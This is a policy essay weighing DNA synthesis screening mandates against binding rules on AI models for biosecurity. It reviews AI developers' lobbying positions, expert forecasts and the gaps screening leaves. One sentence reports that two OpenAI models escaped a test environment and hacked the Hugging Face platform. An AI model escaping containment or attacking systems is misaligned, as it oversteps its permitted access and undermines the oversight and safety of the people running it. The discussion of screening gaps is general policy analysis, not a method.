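In *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean W. Ball argues for concentrating on materials rather than AI models. Ball later signed the June 2026 letter as a senior fellow at FAI. He argues that software is a form of knowledge and spreads like other knowledge. Honest companies would obey a rule on AI models, but someone planning a biological attack has no reason to. The rule would also soon be out of date. The French developer Mistral had just released an open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then about a year old, at a quarter of its size. Training a small biological model could cost as little as $1,000 in rented computing.

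The government would have to remove models, datasets and software from the internet to keep such tools from an attacker, which Ball thought impossible without something like China's national firewall. Laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA are physical and come from specialized suppliers, so regulators can control them without restricting speech or research. Ball proposed mandatory screening, export controls on synthesis machines, and customer checks at data centres and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote users.

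Later evidence strengthens much of this argument. Stewart reports in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that only 3 percent of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, and that eight of the 13 tools one investigation rated high-risk were open source. The developers of Evo, a model that generates genetic sequences, left harmful viral data out of its training, but users have shown that they can add it back, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models, many of them open, match Western ones on tests of potentially dangerous biological skills but have much weaker safeguards.

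Ball's doubts about the danger from chatbots now look weaker. The essay relied partly on a RAND experiment in which access to a language model did not significantly change the quality of attack plans. In a larger trial by the research group Active Site, which IFP describes, 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work. Models from mid-2025 did not substantially help them complete the full set of tasks needed to build a virus. But the participants with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, and models have improved a great deal since.

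The claim that knowledge spreads implies only that safeguards on the best models will stop working once weaker developers catch up. A delay of a year or two is still useful if governments use it to work on vaccines and early warning, and IFP defends screening, too, as a way to gain time.

No frontier AI developer is known to believe that controls on materials make controls on models unnecessary. When OpenAI called physical access a barrier in June 2025, it also promised not to release a highly capable model without adequate safeguards.

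### Controlling both because each barrier leaks

Amodei calls screening a complement to safeguards on AI systems, not a substitute for them. Similarly, Microsoft's blog post *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026), published the day after the joint letter, calls screening essential but "not a comprehensive solution". It says governance must "focus not only on frontier models" but also cover other practical points of control.

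Many policy researchers also favour combining DNA synthesis screening with safeguards on AI models. CSIS argues that no single measure is enough and names model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical chokepoints. FAS (2026) reports that experts it convened converged on layered defences that include both. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, recommends universal screening of orders longer than 50 nucleotides, together with licensed private auditors who would enforce biosecurity safeguards on frontier models. The center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* gives the reason: physical bottlenecks still matter, but they are weakening.

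Safeguards on models and DNA synthesis screening could together stop more attackers than either would alone. If each stopped nine in ten would-be attackers and their failures were unrelated, only one attacker in a hundred would get past both.

In practice, failures of model safeguards and synthesis screening are probably related. Microsoft describes a "capability stack" in which general chatbots make specialized design tools easier to use, and AI agents connect those tools to synthesis companies and automated laboratories. A model that helps someone with the biology may also help them evade screening of their order. Two barriers that tend to fail together protect less than two that fail independently, but this is a reason to strengthen both, since a safeguard that stops a model from helping with evasion also protects the screening.

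The main difficulty with controlling both AI models and DNA synthesis is that safeguards on models sometimes block legitimate scientists. Ball also worried about the effect of broad AI rules on open research. Supporters of layered controls therefore have to show that each layer reduces risk enough to justify the restrictions it adds.

### The suspicion that developers prefer to regulate another industry

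No prominent critic appears to have made this argument in full, but parts of it are common. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the chief executives who signed the joint letter wanted safeguards against a threat "their own technology has helped create". CSIS reports that Vice President J.D. Vance has urged scepticism whenever large technology companies ask for regulation, because heavy rules can protect them from smaller rivals.

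The argument is strongest on incentives. A mandate costs an AI developer nothing. It aims to stop biological attacks at the point where DNA is sold, so once Congress had passed it, a developer could say that the government had already dealt with the worst danger from its models. Lawmakers also have limited time, and they had an alternative to consider when the letter arrived. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would set requirements for frontier models. A developer that wanted to avoid such rules had a clear motive to distract Congress in June 2026.

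If developers were using screening to divert attention from rules on AI models, the companies most opposed to those rules would promote screening the most. They would do so when the rules looked likely, and would present screening as an alternative. Companies that sincerely wanted to control both AI models and synthetic DNA would support the two measures together. A company that wanted to control only synthetic DNA would back screening and argue openly that rules on models don't work.

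### What developers said about rules on their own models

The table compares each company's support for screening with its position on binding AI rules.

| Company | Support for a screening mandate | Position on binding rules for AI models | Reading that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei's essay in January 2026; California's AB 1864 by June 2026 | Endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025; drafted a federal bill in 2026 | Control both |
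| OpenAI | A passing mention in June 2025; S. 3741 and AB 1864 in 2026 | Sought relief from state laws in 2025; asked for mandatory national rules in 2026 | Control both, from 2026 |
| Google | Google DeepMind's endorsement of S. 3741 in July 2026 | Wanted federal law to override state rules in 2025; later position unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Support for S. 3741 in June 2026 | Says governance must cover models and other points; no known position on binding rules | Control both, in words |
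| Meta | Wang's signature in June 2026 | CSIS describes its chief executive as a traditional opponent of AI regulation | Unclear; partly consistent with diversion |

Anthropic supported a binding law on its own models before it is known to have supported one on DNA providers. It endorsed SB 53 before California passed the bill in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, to report serious incidents, and to follow their plans or pay penalties. Amodei called for mandatory screening four months after the bill passed. If Anthropic were using screening to divert attention from rules on its models, it would have supported screening first.

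SB 53 may have required little change from Anthropic, which wrote that the bill would formalize practices it already followed and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier California proposal. But Anthropic's 2026 federal draft goes well beyond disclosure. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which a company trying to avoid regulation would not propose.

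OpenAI changed its position. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills before state legislatures and offered to share data voluntarily in return. This account comes from Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion article by a lawyer who favoured the request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53 that year.

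OpenAI had the most reason to use screening as a diversion from rules on AI models in 2025, when it was resisting them. But its White House submissions that year did not mention screening, and its June post mentioned it only in passing. OpenAI began to support a mandate in 2026, at about the same time it began asking for binding rules on itself. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which calls for a federal framework based on state safety laws, is dated 3 June, the day the joint letter appeared.

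OpenAI continued to support both mandatory screening and rules on AI models. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) welcomed frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to improve their cybersecurity. On 9 September, Lehane endorsed the screening bill AB 1864 alongside three AI bills. He also called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

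Self-interest may still explain part of this. OpenAI made its August request a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so it had reason to repair its reputation. The hack can't explain the June blueprint, which came first. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could form a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He added that the protections might be needed anyway.

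The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes this criticism more sharply, saying that large laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list and that OpenAI has said nothing about the Florida attorney general's proposal for criminal sanctions. OpenAI does seem to choose rules it finds acceptable. But Lehane wants the federal rules to apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories and to exempt start-ups. If Congress wrote the law that way, it would limit the burden on small rivals.

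The moat argument also conflicts with the diversion argument, because a company that wants strict AI rules in order to hurt its competitors isn't using DNA screening to avoid those rules. Both motives would be selfish, but only the desire to avoid AI rules would make a screening mandate a replacement for rules on models. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives little support for that motive.

Google's position is less clear. In March 2025 it wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and sixteen months later Google DeepMind endorsed S. 3741. That sequence alone fits what critics would expect, but Google may have changed its mind about AI rules in between, as OpenAI did.

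Microsoft has backed S. 3741 in its own name, though not in its publications on the screening study. In a June 2026 post, it explains the bill's screening requirements, audits and enforcement, and says it "strongly supports efforts like this". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have now all publicly supported the Senate bill. Microsoft also argues in the post that screening "does not regulate ideas", which resembles Ball's reasoning. But it says that effective governance must cover frontier models too, without saying whether the law should require developers to protect them. A company could accept layered defences in principle and still prefer to keep its own safeguards voluntary.

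Meta best fits the critics' account, although the evidence is thin. CSIS counts Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among "traditionally staunch opponents of AI regulations", but notes that he accepts that bioweapons deserve special attention. Alexandr Wang, who signed the letter as the company's chief AI officer, had already warned about AI and lethal pathogens in a March 2025 paper. If Meta were using screening to avoid rules on open models, it would have good reason to promote the mandate, but Wang's signature is the company's only known support.

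### How much risk a mandate would remove

The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to quantifying the benefit. In 2025 it asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert's starting estimate was 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies then prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen orders and customers.

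The two measures together removed about nine-tenths of the added risk, but the summary gives no separate estimate for screening. If each measure helps at least a little, screening alone would leave the risk between 0.4 and 1.25 percent. The scenario also assumed that major economies, not just the United States, required screening, so a US mandate alone would probably achieve less.

These forecasts are rough guesses about an event that has never happened. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in 2025. Forecasters may also overestimate AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of the Active Site trial.

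In IFP's model of screening, an attacker may give up before ordering, find a provider that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or be reported to the police. An attacker who fails can try again. IFP's targets for 2030 are that more than 80 percent of providers screen and that 90 percent of providers recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If an attacker picked a provider at random and both targets were only just met, a first order would still succeed about 28 percent of the time. Much of the protection must therefore come from the fear of being caught and from reports to the police.

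IFP argues that partial coverage can deter people, citing LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because car thieves steal for profit and can choose easier crimes, while someone determined to cause a pandemic may accept a high risk of arrest.

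It also works only if attackers can't tell which providers screen, and IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. The November 2026 policy may create this problem, since grant recipients have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could look for the others. A national mandate would reduce the problem, because an attacker would have to assume that any provider serving US customers might screen.

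Even a well-enforced mandate would leave gaps, which experts describe in broadly similar terms:

- **Foreign providers.** Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, expects foreign companies to comply so as to keep their American customers, but a provider that sells only elsewhere could ignore the law.
- **Existing machines.** *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that benchtop synthesizers also escape any monitoring that compares orders across companies. Rules on new sales don't change machines already in laboratories.
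- **Natural samples.** IFP considers live pathogens a chokepoint of comparable importance, because modifying one is far easier than building a genome. Screening matters most for viruses that are almost impossible to obtain otherwise, such as smallpox, which Stewart notes is held at two secure sites.
- **Novel sequences.** CSIS counts only 63 regulated pathogens and toxins on the main US list and about 150 with export controls included, so a new design could match none of them, although good screening software looks beyond exact matches.

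These gaps are a reason to keep safeguards on models. A chatbot's refusal to guide an attack doesn't depend on whether the attacker's material comes from a foreign provider, an old machine or a natural sample. The argument is weaker for novel sequences, because many of the tools that design them are open, and restrictions on the largest chatbots affect those tools only indirectly. IFP accepts that some risk would remain even with 80 or 90 percent coverage, and also wants controls on biological AI models.

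Screening also covers gaps in model safeguards, so neither measure can replace the other. Safeguards do little to stop people who already have the skills, or who use an open model with its protections removed, but screening can stop some people in both groups.

Developers could maintain safeguards on their models voluntarily, so whether the law should require them is a further question. The Frontier Model Forum says frontier developers have committed to research, implement and share measures against biological misuse. The Belfer Center considers voluntary commitments vulnerable to competition. Anthropic made a similar point when it endorsed SB 53, warning that developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. SB 53 only partly addresses this concern, because it requires a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it but lets the developer decide which biological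 safeguards the plan contains.
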